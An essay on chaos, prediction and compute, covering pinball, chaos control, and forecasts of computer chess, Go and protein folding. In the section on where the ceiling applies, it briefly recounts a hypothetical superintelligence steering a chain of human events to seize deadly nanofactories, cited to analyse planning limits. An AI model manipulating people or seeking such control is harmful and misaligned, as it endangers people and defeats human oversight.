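Extra compute could make weather forecasts more accurate because the equations were too large to solve in full and estimating the starting state took enormous calculation. Pinball's geometry is simple enough to work out with a straightedge and compass, yet no computer could predict where the ball will be after a few dozen bounces. Some writers on AI use examples like this to argue that even a machine with unlimited compute would be poor at certain things, and a few conclude that it would plan hardly better than people do. The arithmetic holds up well, but the conclusion about planning is much weaker.

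### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers only the top of the table, where three round disks stand in a triangle. The table is flat and frictionless, the ball never loses speed, and the player tries to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible. A real machine, with its slope and sprung bumpers, is harder to predict.

Suppose the ball is heading for a disk of radius R, on a line that passes the disk's centre at a distance b. It strikes the disk at an angle θ, where

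b = R sin θ,

and its direction changes by 2θ. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side. Because the disk is curved, this ball strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ), so the two balls leave in directions that differ by 2dθ. By the time they have crossed the gap L to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

2L dθ = (2L/R) · db/cos θ.

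Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R. Heninger uses disks with a radius of 2 cm, separated by gaps of 5 cm, so this factor is at least 5.

An atom is about 10^-10 metres across. Twelve bounces multiply an error of that size by 5^12, or about 2.4 × 10^8, so it grows to about 2.4 cm. One ball could then hit a disk squarely while the other missed it. The true growth is somewhat faster, because the calculation ignores the errors in direction that build up from one bounce to the next.

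### Why a faster computer does not help

Computing a ball's path through twelve bounces takes perhaps a few hundred arithmetic steps, and a computer a billion times faster would give the same answer sooner. The limit on prediction comes from how precisely anyone can measure or set the ball's starting position. If the starting error is ε₀, the earlier formula for forecast range implies that the error stays below 2 cm for ln(2 cm/ε₀)/ln 5 bounces.

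| Starting error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 0.1 millimetre | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometre (an atom) | 11.9 |

Compute can help only indirectly, for example by helping someone design a sharper camera or a rounder ball. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces for this reason. But even if every tenfold increase in compute made the measurement ten times more precise, each increase would add only about 1.4 predictable bounces. The number of predictable bounces therefore grows at best logarithmically with compute, and it stops growing once precision stops improving.

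Heninger puts the final limit at about the width of an atom, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which determining an object's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. The principle is less strict for something as heavy as a pinball. An 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second could have a starting error as small as around 10^-17 metres, which is precise enough to predict about 22 bounces, though atomic bumps on the ball and disks would presumably spoil the forecast much sooner. The correction makes little practical difference, since ten million times more precision would add only ten bounces.

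### From bounces to plans

Guinn's *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) applies similar reasoning to intelligence in general. The singularity is the idea that machines will design ever more intelligent machines, so that intelligence grows exponentially. Guinn defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future, foresee how one's actions would change it and choose accordingly. If exponential growth in knowledge extends foresight only linearly, intelligence by this definition also grows slowly.

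The simplest example in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* is a number x that becomes x² − 1.9 every second. A starting error of 10^-10 ruins the forecast after 49 seconds, and a millionfold gain in accuracy extends this to 74 seconds. Reducing the error to about 10^-35 metres, which Guinn takes to be the smallest distance anyone could ever measure, only about triples the original 49 seconds. In a simulation of three bodies moving under each other's gravity, the same reduction extends the forecast from 1,865 seconds to 10,394. Guinn concludes that accurate predictions of human events more than minutes, hours or days ahead may be impossible for anyone.

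Errors grow far more slowly in some other systems, so forecasts can reach much further ahead. AI Impacts gives the example of rock in the Earth's mantle, which may also move chaotically. Its Lyapunov time is probably tens of millions of years, so this chaos does not limit any human plan.

Guinn also argues that planning has diminishing returns even without chaos, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step a planner looks ahead. In a test with a chess program, doubling the search beyond about half a million positions changed the chosen move only around 5% of the time. But Guinn concedes that a player who found a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games. Similarly, a machine able to predict share prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading. These concessions weaken the conclusion considerably, because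 a small advantage in foresight can matter a great deal in a contest.

### How much room is left above people

AI Impacts uses the word headroom for the gap between human ability and the best possible performance. Tic-tac-toe has none because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess has plenty, since computers can beat the best humans. Predicting a pinball's path has very little, because no predictor can do it for more than a few bounces.

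Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, suggest that running a company or a country also leaves little room to outperform people. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect AI to be far better than people at engineering, where someone can test a design before building it. They expect a much smaller advantage in long-term strategy, where planners can judge a strategy only after trying it and, they think, have to rely on rules of thumb.

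Their Swedish evidence comes from army entrance tests of men who later entered various occupations.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 |
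| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers on intelligence tests, about three standard deviations above the mean. AI Impacts responds that chief executives could also score below that level if intelligence tends to come at the expense of something else they need, such as charisma. It adds that good rules of thumb can be hard to find and use, so the best possible performance in a chaotic setting may still take great skill.

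Chief executives don't fit the theory well. Barak and Edelman judge how long-range a decision is partly by how many people it involves, so their theory implies that intelligence should matter least at the top of large firms. But the heads of large firms score about as high as lawyers, and well above the heads of small firms. Large firms may have more candidates to choose from. If so, an occupation's average score is a poor measure of how useful intelligence is in it. The data also cover only the human range of intelligence, and a machine might be far outside it.

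### Steering needs less foresight than predicting

People can plan in a chaotic world well enough to run railways and pension schemes. A superintelligence would face the same chaos with better forecasts, so chaos should not prevent it from planning either.

Heninger anticipated this objection. Professional pinball players catch the ball with a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat the shot. They mostly avoid the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically. Heninger sees this as evidence that chaos limits skill, because a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Critics see it as a refutation, because the players score highly anyway. The critics are right about the score, but the same strategy would work no matter how many bounces ahead a player could predict.

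A player would need much less precision if they could also correct the ball's path with a slight push after every bounce among the disks. To keep the ball within 1 mm of a chosen path, they would need to know its position to roughly 0.2 mm at each push, because the error grows about fivefold before the next one. Predicting twelve bounces without corrections takes a measurement two million times finer. With fast enough equipment, the player could keep the ball bouncing indefinitely.

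*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) presents a general method for turning chaotic motion into any of a large number of repeating cycles. The method uses small, well-timed changes to one adjustable setting, and it can work even when nobody knows the system's equations in advance.

In the logistic map at r = 4, for example, a controller can hold x at 0.75, a value it would otherwise leave after the slightest nudge. If x has drifted to 0.751, raising r to 4.0107 for one step brings it back to 0.75. If the controller can measure x only to within 0.0001, the correction will be slightly wrong and x may be off by 0.0002 at the next step. The controller can then measure and correct x again, so the error never gets much larger. Without corrections, the error would grow enough to make a forecast useless within about a dozen steps.

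The controller has to wait until x happens to come close to 0.75. The wait averages about 700 steps if r can change by at most 0.01, and about 70 if it can change by 0.1. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) found a faster way. Because small nudges have large effects later, a controller can use them to steer the system to a chosen state, even with some noise.

NASA did something similar with the gravity of several bodies, which Guinn uses as an example of limited foresight. In 1982, mission controllers wanted to send the ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet, but it had very little fuel left. According to David Darling's *International Cometary Explorer*, they began a series of 15 small burns that exploited the gravitational instability around two points between the Earth, Moon and Sun. The spacecraft later passed through the comet's tail.

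*The Control of Dynamical Systems* includes a warning that a small push usually turns one chaotic motion into another, and that the mathematician John von Neumann was wrong to think well-placed pushes could steady every unstable motion. Ott and colleagues' results show that the warning is too pessimistic for systems with only a few important variables. It is more convincing for the atmosphere, which has far more variables and is hard to push. Corrections also have to arrive faster than the errors grow and can never stop for long, and in a contest an opponent may be making corrections too.

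Long-term plans can also rely on repeated correction. In *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen (2021) modelled a decision-maker who receives new forecasts each period and can change course, although sudden changes cost disproportionately more than gradual ones. They found that short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones, even when changing course is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. This weakens Barak and Edelman's argument, since a company could pursue a ten-year goal by forecasting the next few months well and adjusting as it went. Repeated correction doesn't help with decisions that nobody can revise, such as which crop to plant this spring.

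### Where the ceiling applies

Engineers often deal with chaos by choosing a different design. Aceso Under Glass' *Applications of Chaos* (2024) gives the example of trebuchets, medieval siege engines that hobbyists still build for throwing contests. The arm and sling can behave like a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. A design that can only be simulated by following that motion through many error doublings will not win. In an informal poll, six of 36 engineers had used chaos theory to explain to a boss why something was impossible, and it had worked for five of them. The sample is tiny, but knowing the limit kept these engineers from pursuing the wrong solution.

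People can also estimate the odds of different outcomes. Nobody can predict when a particular pinball will escape from the disks, but a few thousand launches are enough to estimate what share will last five bounces. When such odds are stable, they are often easy to estimate, and more compute then adds little.

Chaos rules out exact predictions far ahead when there is no chance to correct them. AI Impacts mentions a story people tell about superintelligence, in which a machine says something that makes its listener speak in a slightly different tone to the next person. This starts a chain of events that ends with the machine controlling deadly nanofactories. No amount of compute could make that plan reliable, because the chain would pass through something unpredictable. A machine that checked its progress every day and adjusted its plan would not face the same limit. Neither would one proving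 theorems or writing software, since neither task requires predicting a chaotic system.

Some readers objected that Heninger and Johnson had combined two separate claims, that a superintelligence would not know everything and that it might have little advantage over people. The pinball calculation supports the first claim, but the second doesn't follow. If a capability consists of predicting single events in a chaotic system, a forecaster can estimate its ceiling from the rate of error growth and the best available measurements. For most other capabilities, the calculation gives no reason to expect a ceiling near the human level, and the forecaster has to look at how compute has affected performance on the task itself.

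## Computer chess and Go

This question is easier to study in chess and Go than in most tasks, because players in both games have numerical ratings and programs have competed against people for decades. In the 1990s, IBM's engineers used a measured relation between speed and strength to estimate how fast a machine had to be to match the world chess champion, and their estimate was about right. In 2007, one of them used the growth of computing power to predict that a champion Go machine would arrive within ten years. One arrived in nine, but it worked quite differently from what he had expected.

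Both games use the Elo scale, which converts results into a single number. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In the Elo rating system, a player who leads an opponent by 100 points has an expected score of 64%. The expected score rises to 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. A beginner at chess has a rating of about 800. The human record is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014.

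### The price of looking ahead

A chess program examines each legal move, each reply, each reply to that, and so on, which produces a branching tree of positions. No program can follow the whole tree to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of plies (single moves by one side) and scores the positions there with an evaluation function. A simple one counts a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. The program then chooses its move by working backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move.

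A player has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking eight plies ahead means scoring 35^8 positions, or about two trillion. Programmers reduce this number with alpha-beta pruning, in which the program stops checking replies to a move once it finds one that makes the move worse than another it has already examined. This cuts the effective number of choices per ply to roughly its square root, or about six, so searching eight plies takes under two million positions, though each further ply still multiplies the work by about six.

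Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured how much searching one ply deeper improved his chess program Belle by having versions with different search depths play each other. Each extra ply added about 200 rating points. Since each ply multiplies the computation required by about six, a tenfold increase in speed should add 200/log₁₀(6), or about 257 points.

### The sum behind Deep Blue

In 1989, the world champion Garry Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought, a machine that searched 700,000 positions a second. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, estimated how fast a machine would have to be to match him. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher than Deep Thought's, and they added another 200 because he had studied the machine's games. At 200 points for each extra ply (a move by one side) searched, closing the 550-point gap would take about three more plies. Each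 ply required about six times the speed, so the machine would have to be 6³, or 216, times faster and search about 150 million positions a second.

Their new machine, Deep Blue, searched about 200 million positions a second, according to IBM. It beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in New York in May 1997 (Internet Chess Club, 2025). The team had also used a rougher rule, which Thompson and colleagues quote, that each tenfold increase in speed adds 200 points. By that rule, closing the gap required about 390 million positions a second, so Deep Blue's speed fell between the two estimates.

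Deep Blue's 1997 match win over Kasparov alone doesn't show that it was the stronger player. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 2006 as the year a machine's rating first passed the best human rating. Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 that year, and Kasparov's best was 2,851.

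More than speed changed between Deep Thought and Deep Blue. Deep Thought's chip only generated moves and had about 36,000 transistors. Deep Blue's chip had over a million, and its evaluation function took up two thirds of the chip's area. Hsu, who designed the chips, later wrote that searching deeper had kept improving the program, as he had hoped, but that better evaluation and more selective search had also helped.

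The engineers also had reason to expect smaller gains, because in Ken Thompson's experiments with the chess machine Belle, the gain from each extra ply shrank noticeably beyond eight plies. But the slowdown did not appear in the faster machines that followed. Deep Thought and a rival, Hitech, both played well above the level that Belle's curve implied for their speed. Hsu and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested that Belle was not designed to make good use of greater speed. Speeding up a fixed program can understate the gains from faster hardware, because programmers rewrite their programs to suit the new hardware.

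Earlier predictions were not based on a measured relation between computing power and playing strength, and they were less accurate. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted a computer world champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early. Kasparov said in 1988 that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, but Deep Thought beat one in a tournament that same year.

### Sixty years of chess programs

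Thompson and colleagues compared 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, measuring compute in positions searched per second. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points, close to the figures from Belle and IBM, and compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. At the growth rate given earlier (38%, or 0.14 orders of magnitude, a year), programs would be expected to gain 34 points a year; they actually gained 37.6.

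Programs improved throughout the period, and the 242 points include much of that improvement, so better programming accounts for far more than the missing four points and hardware for far less than the other 34. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates that the recent chess program Stockfish, running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, would play as well as Deep Blue did on a supercomputer. Grace, in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compared programs on equal hardware and found that the best program of 2013 was about 256 points stronger than the best of 2006. That is about 37 points a year from software alone, although nearly all of the gain came in one jump.

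When Thompson and colleagues compared changes in ratings with changes in compute, as they had for weather, the estimate for chess fell to 93 points per tenfold increase and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that compute caused the progress therefore comes mainly from direct tests like Ken Thompson's. Chess programmers also improved their methods at a fairly steady pace, and without those improvements the long-run trend would have predicted ratings much less accurately.

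Even with this good fit, predicted dates can be far off. Programs typically fell about 180 points above or below the line, which is nearly five years of progress.

Exponential growth in computing produced only a steady climb in chess Elo ratings, which many people read as poor returns. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports that when the previous post in its series made this argument, some readers objected that a steady climb in Elo is exponential improvement in quality. Both descriptions fit the data, because returns that look logarithmic in Elo points follow a power law in the odds of winning. A roughly tenfold increase in compute adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds by about four, so the odds grow as roughly the 0.6 power of compute.

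### Why the recipe failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player has about 200 possible moves at each turn, so four moves can lead to 1.6 billion positions, compared with 1.5 million in chess. According to The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead, even with pruning.

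The search would also have been nearly useless, because nobody knew how to score the positions at the end of it. Stones don't have individual values as chess pieces do. A position's value depends on which groups the opponent can still capture, and one stone can determine whether a large group survives. David Fotland gave his program, The Many Faces of Go, about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, and used them to narrow each turn to five or ten moves. He called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". Programs of this kind had no equivalent of the 200 points that chess programs gained with each extra ply, so faster hardware could do little to improve them.

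### Random games in place of judgement

From about 2006, Go programmers got around the evaluation problem by using random games, as Jonathan Schaeffer and two colleagues explain in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* To judge a position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many thousands of times. If it wins 73% of the random games that begin with one move and 54% of those that begin with another, it prefers the first.

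Monte Carlo tree search combines these random games with a growing tree of positions. The program follows the tree to a position at its edge and plays a random game from there. It then adds the result to the record of every position along the path and extends the tree by one position. It returns more often to moves that have done well but keeps trying some it has hardly explored, so the tree grows deepest along the most promising lines.

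With more compute, a Go program could simulate more games and estimate each move's winning percentage more accurately. The error in that percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so four times as many games halve it. A move with 7 wins in 10 games has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, while one with 65,000 wins in 100,000 has a margin of 0.15 points. Grace reports tests on Go programs in which each doubling of the simulations added around 100 Elo points, though later doublings added less.

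Go programs then used more compute, partly because more compute improved play under the new method. In 2008, MoGo's developers moved the program onto supercomputers, which sharply raised the cost of Go hardware. In 2009, Schaeffer's group beat a leading professional on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, the program Crazy Stone later beat a top professional with a four-stone head start, which put it at the level of a very strong amateur.

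### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, kept the tree search and added two neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from large numbers of values set in training. One network suggested moves to consider and the other estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained them on human games and then on games that AlphaGo played against itself. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017.

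Thompson and colleagues estimated Elo ratings for 104 Go programs from their opponents' ranks and the head starts the programs received. Ratings rose by 246 points per tenfold increase in compute, almost the same as in chess, but compute explained only 49% of the variation. A typical program's rating differed from the trend line by about 396 points, equivalent to a 40-fold difference in compute. An estimate of the compute needed for a champion Go program, based on this trend, could easily have been wrong by that much. In chess, the typical error is equivalent to less than a sixfold difference.

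Go programs gained about 84 points a year, so a miss of 396 points puts the date off by a little under five years, as in chess. Changes in compute predicted changes in rating better in Go than in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 209 points, and the relationship was clearly statistically significant.

### How the Go forecasts did

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player, told the newspaper in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". It took 19 years. Some evidence already contradicted his estimate at the time. Throughout the 1990s, programs competed for the Ing prizes by playing strong young players, who gave them a head start of several stones. Grace found that the head start the programs needed fell by a little under one stone a year. At that rate, a program that needed thirteen stones would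 have caught up with those players in about fifteen years, and with the champions soon after.

Hsu made the most explicit compute forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). He expected a champion Go machine within ten years, using the same brute-force search as Deep Blue. He thought better pruning would keep the search tree manageable, but judging which stones were safe might require searching up to a million further positions for each position scored. He therefore needed a machine about a million times faster than Deep Blue. He expected the speedup to come from three factors of 100: newer chips, running 480 of them together, and ten more years of hardware progress.

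The prediction was right about the date but wrong about the method. A critic in Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* replied that Monte Carlo search was the most promising direction, which was a better guess.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | Computer chess champion within 10 years | Took 40 years |
| Garry Kasparov | 1988 | No chess grandmaster loses to a computer before 2000 | Wrong the same year |
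| Deep Blue team | 1995 | Level with Kasparov at 150 million positions a second | Won at 200 million in 1997 |
| Piet Hut | 1997 | Go may take 100 years or more | Took 19 years |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 2007 | Champion Go machine within 10 years, by brute force | Took 9 years, by another method |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Superhuman Go in 4 years | Took 5 years |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | Superhuman Go within 5 years | Took 1 year |

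The last two forecasts come from *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), and the table measures the Go results up to the match against Lee. Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength without using figures for compute. Progress then slowed for a few years, so extending the trend in 2014 would probably have given a later and less accurate date.

People who extended a measured trend do well in the table, but it contains only a few memorable forecasts, and Bowling's was an informal judgement. Other experts were much too pessimistic. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, thought Go would take about another decade, and Schaeffer had once thought he would not live to see it. As Brundage points out, nobody had surveyed experts properly, so the common claim that they all expected to wait ten more years rests on a few quotations.

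### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Brundage argued that much of AlphaGo's apparent leap came from hardware. A version with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. The largest version used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program. With the same method, the extra hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 (amateur strength) to well over 3,000 (professional strength).

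Brundage also forecast AlphaGo's rating on the eve of the match against Lee. DeepMind's hardware tests had allowed two seconds a move, but the match would allow several minutes. He extended the trend to the longer time and got a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. AlphaGo's victory fits that estimate, but DeepMind had also improved the program since the tests, so it is unclear from the result how much the extra thinking time contributed.

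The main problem with this account is that earlier programs couldn't have used the same hardware nearly as well. Crazy Stone used no graphics chips. AlphaGo's networks made good use of those chips, and even without tree search they played better than every earlier program. More hardware explains the difference between the small and large versions of AlphaGo, but not why the small version could benefit so much from additional hardware.

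Later results are even harder to explain by compute. In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by playing itself. Thompson and colleagues give it a rating of 5,135, compared with 3,800 for the best human player. On their fitted line, that 1,335-point gap corresponds to more than 200,000 times as much compute, and DeepMind had not increased its hardware by nearly that much since the match with Lee. Ratings based largely on games between related programs can exaggerate differences, but probably not by enough to explain the discrepancy. The victories of 2015 and 2016 were roughly on trend once the hardware is included, but AlphaGo Zero was much stronger than the earlier relation between compute and strength would predict.

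### Single games and unreadable networks

Nobody can predict every move of a game between two strong players, and one different move early on can lead to a very different game. A rating doesn't require this because it averages over many games. If two players are evenly matched and never draw, 100 games are enough to measure the difference in their strength to within about 35 points, and 1,000 games to within about 11. Both margins are small compared with the 242 points associated with a tenfold increase in compute.

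AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one, the score that a lead of about 240 rating points produces on average. A forecaster who knew of such a lead would have expected Lee to win about one game in five, but could not have predicted from the ratings that he would win the fourth.

The players also make a new choice at every move. A program that misjudges a position can often recover if it detects the danger a few moves later, much as the pinball player can correct the ball after each bounce. The program's strength depends on how often it makes mistakes and how serious they are, and extra search reduces both.

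Nobody could read the values inside AlphaGo's networks the way programmers could read Deep Blue's evaluation function, line by line. This did not affect AlphaGo's rating, which depends only on results. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo still became stronger with more hardware. In chess, Adrien (2024) reports that LC0, which relies on a large neural network, was only four points behind Stockfish on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, although Stockfish searches far more positions.

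Forecasters did need to understand the programs to foresee a change of method. They could not have predicted from the ratings of Go programs in 2005 that evaluating positions by playing random games would work so well, or from the records of Monte Carlo programs how much learned evaluation would add.

Chess ratings may eventually stop rising however much hardware and methods improve. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so once an engine can always hold the draw, no opponent can gain rating points by beating it. His limit of about 4,000 is a guess, but the reasoning is sound if chess is a draw, as most experts believe. On the Swedish list, the top rating rose 28 points, from 3,558 in July 2020 to 3,586 in November 2024, when the old trend implied a gain of about 160. Some of that slowdown may come from the association's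 choice of test machines. If the top rating had resumed its old pace in November 2024, it would pass 4,000 in about 2035.

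## Protein folding

After Deep Blue, IBM chose protein folding as the next problem for a record-breaking computer. In 1999 it announced a machine that would simulate how proteins take their shape, and said how fast it would be. Computers later reached that speed, and simulations improved greatly. But the program that learned to predict protein shapes reliably, in 2020, did so without simulating folding.

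### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, often several hundred, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can find the order of the amino acids cheaply, but working out a single shape in the laboratory takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that experimenters had solved the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

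People use "the protein folding problem" for two questions: what final shape a given sequence will take, and how the chain gets there. A program can predict the shape without showing how the chain reaches it.

Thompson and colleagues cite an early estimate that a moderate-sized protein has 10^300 possible shapes, far too many to try one by one. Molecular dynamics instead simulates the physics. The program calculates the forces on every atom in the protein and the surrounding water, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. Hydrogen atoms vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), so each step can cover only one or two femtoseconds. Simulating a millisecond of the protein's motion takes at least 500 billion steps.

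TechGlimpse's *IBM's Blue Gene exploring Protein Folding mystery* gives a crude estimate of the computation needed to simulate one protein folding. Simulating 100 microseconds takes 10^11 steps, and each step requires calculating about 10^9 interactions among 32,000 atoms. A computer performing 10^15 operations a second (a petaflop) would need three years, or roughly 10^23 operations in total.

### Which errors matter

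The atoms in a protein-folding simulation move chaotically, but this is less of a problem than it sounds because a protein can reach the same folded shape from many starting positions.

Errors in the forces are more serious. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* explains that the folded shape is often only slightly more stable than the unfolded chain. A minor error can therefore make the wrong shape the most stable one. Folding also rearranges the whole chain, which amplifies small mistakes in the individual forces. A faster computer using the same forces would only reach the wrong answer sooner, although long runs help researchers detect these errors.

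Rounding and step size cause another error, a slow drift in the total energy. Fitch, Rayshubskiy and colleagues, in *Progress in Scaling Biomolecular Simulations to Petaflop Scale Platforms*, give the example of a drift equivalent to 0.07 degrees per nanosecond. This adds a harmless 0.7 degrees over 10 nanoseconds, but 70 degrees over a microsecond. Their program kept the drift to about one degree in 1.6 microseconds.

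### Blue Gene

IBM announced Blue Gene on 6 December 1999, with a budget of $100 million. *IBM supercomputer "Blue Gene" to probe gene mysteries* (Auchard, 1999) reported that the machine would exceed a petaflop, making it 1,000 times as powerful as Deep Blue and 500 times as powerful as any existing computer. Construction would take up to five years. The researchers would start with a chain of 50 amino acids. IBM's head of research, Paul Horn, imagined doctors one day using a computer to analyse a patient's tissue and prescribe a treatment on the spot. Computerworld reported that the first big folding calculation would take a year, compared with 1,000 years on the supercomputers of the time.

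In IT World Canada's *Blue Gene to bridge petaflop performance*, project member Newns said that folding takes about a millisecond. By the crude estimate above, a petaflop machine would need thirty years to simulate that. The estimate counted an interaction between every pair of atoms. IBM's program reduced the work considerably by calculating direct forces only between nearby atoms and using a faster method for the rest. In a system of 43,222 atoms, this left about 9 million pairs to calculate directly, or 1% of the total.

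The first machine, Blue Gene/L, came out in November 2004, within the five years. Its largest installation reached 280.6 trillion operations a second on a standard test (CRN, *IBM Teams With DOE To Build Supercomputer 30X Faster Than BlueGene*), a little over a quarter of the promised speed. In June 2007 IBM announced Blue Gene/P, a model capable of the promised petaflop. According to *Overview of the IBM Blue Gene/P project* (IBM Blue Gene team, 2008), reaching that speed took 72 racks of processors, and the largest system installed by the end of 2007 had 16.

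Fitch and colleagues used a smaller Blue Gene/L, with a peak of 112 trillion operations a second. They ran 26 simulations of rhodopsin, a light-sensing protein in the eye, each covering 100 nanoseconds, and a few more covering a microsecond or longer. They also simulated lysozyme, an enzyme, for 700 nanoseconds at a time to study how it unfolds when heated. These were long simulations for the period, but a microsecond is a thousandth of the time Newns had given for folding.

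Blue Gene succeeded as a computer. Blue Gene/L topped the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers seven times in a row, and scientists used it for far more than biology, as IBM had planned. *IBM gears up to gene challenge* (Crease, 2003) noted that the company was already recruiting users in fields such as climate research and earthquake prediction, and warned that changes in science can turn long projects into white elephants.

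### Anton

D. E. Shaw Research, a private company, got much further with simulation by building a computer only for molecular dynamics. For comparison, Duan and Kollman ran the first microsecond-long simulation of a protein in water in 1998, and it took two months of computing even though the protein had just 36 amino acids. The protein collapsed and formed some of its coils but did not fold completely, according to *When fast is better*.

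The company's machine, Anton, simulated a small protein fragment folding from a fully stretched chain in a 100-microsecond run. *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process* reports that Anton also simulated an already folded protein for a millisecond. Later simulations captured several fast-folding proteins folding and unfolding repeatedly. IBM's basic idea was therefore sound, at least for small proteins that fold quickly.

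*Functional, pathogenic, and pharmacological roles of protein folding intermediates* reports that Anton can simulate chains of nearly 100 amino acids for a few milliseconds, and argues that brute force is unlikely ever to cover the many processes that take seconds or longer. A rival machine, MDGRAPE-4a, simulates about a microsecond a day for a system of 100,000 atoms. Its developers estimate that the latest Anton is 10 to 100 times faster, according to *Accelerators for Classical Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecules*. At that speed, Anton would take 27 to 270 years to simulate one second of a protein's motion in a system of that size.

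### How AlphaFold learned the shapes

Since 1994, researchers have tested structure prediction in a competition held every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers give out sequences whose structures have not yet been made public, and independent assessors compare the teams' predictions with the laboratory results. The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. It is the average percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is 10^-10 metres, roughly the width of an atom).

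Scores improved slowly until 2016, and methods still could not predict hard proteins accurately. Scores then jumped in 2018 and again in 2020, when Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2. Excluding the worst-predicted 5% of each protein, its median error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. The median GDT_TS for the best predictions passed 90.

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lining up their sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to match. Positions that vary together are therefore probably close in space. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and revises it through 48 stages. It works on the pairs in groups of three, because the distances between any three amino acids have to form a possible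 triangle. The final part of the network starts with all the amino acids at a single point, then moves and turns each one into place. The result then goes back through the network for correction.

DeepMind trained the network to reproduce structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of laboratory results. It then trained the network again with the addition of an earlier version's highest-confidence predictions, drawn from about 350,000 other sequences. Each training run used 128 processor cores for about eleven days. The finished program predicts the structure of a 384-amino-acid protein in around a minute on one graphics chip.

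Thompson and colleagues put the largest system in their protein data, evidently AlphaFold 2, at about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about an eighth of the crude estimate for simulating one protein for 100 microseconds.

| Method | What it provides | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every shape | One protein's structure | 10^300 shapes |
| Molecular dynamics, crude early estimate | 100 microseconds of one protein's motion | About 10^23 operations |
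| Training AlphaFold 2 | A program for predicting structures in general | About 10^22 operations |
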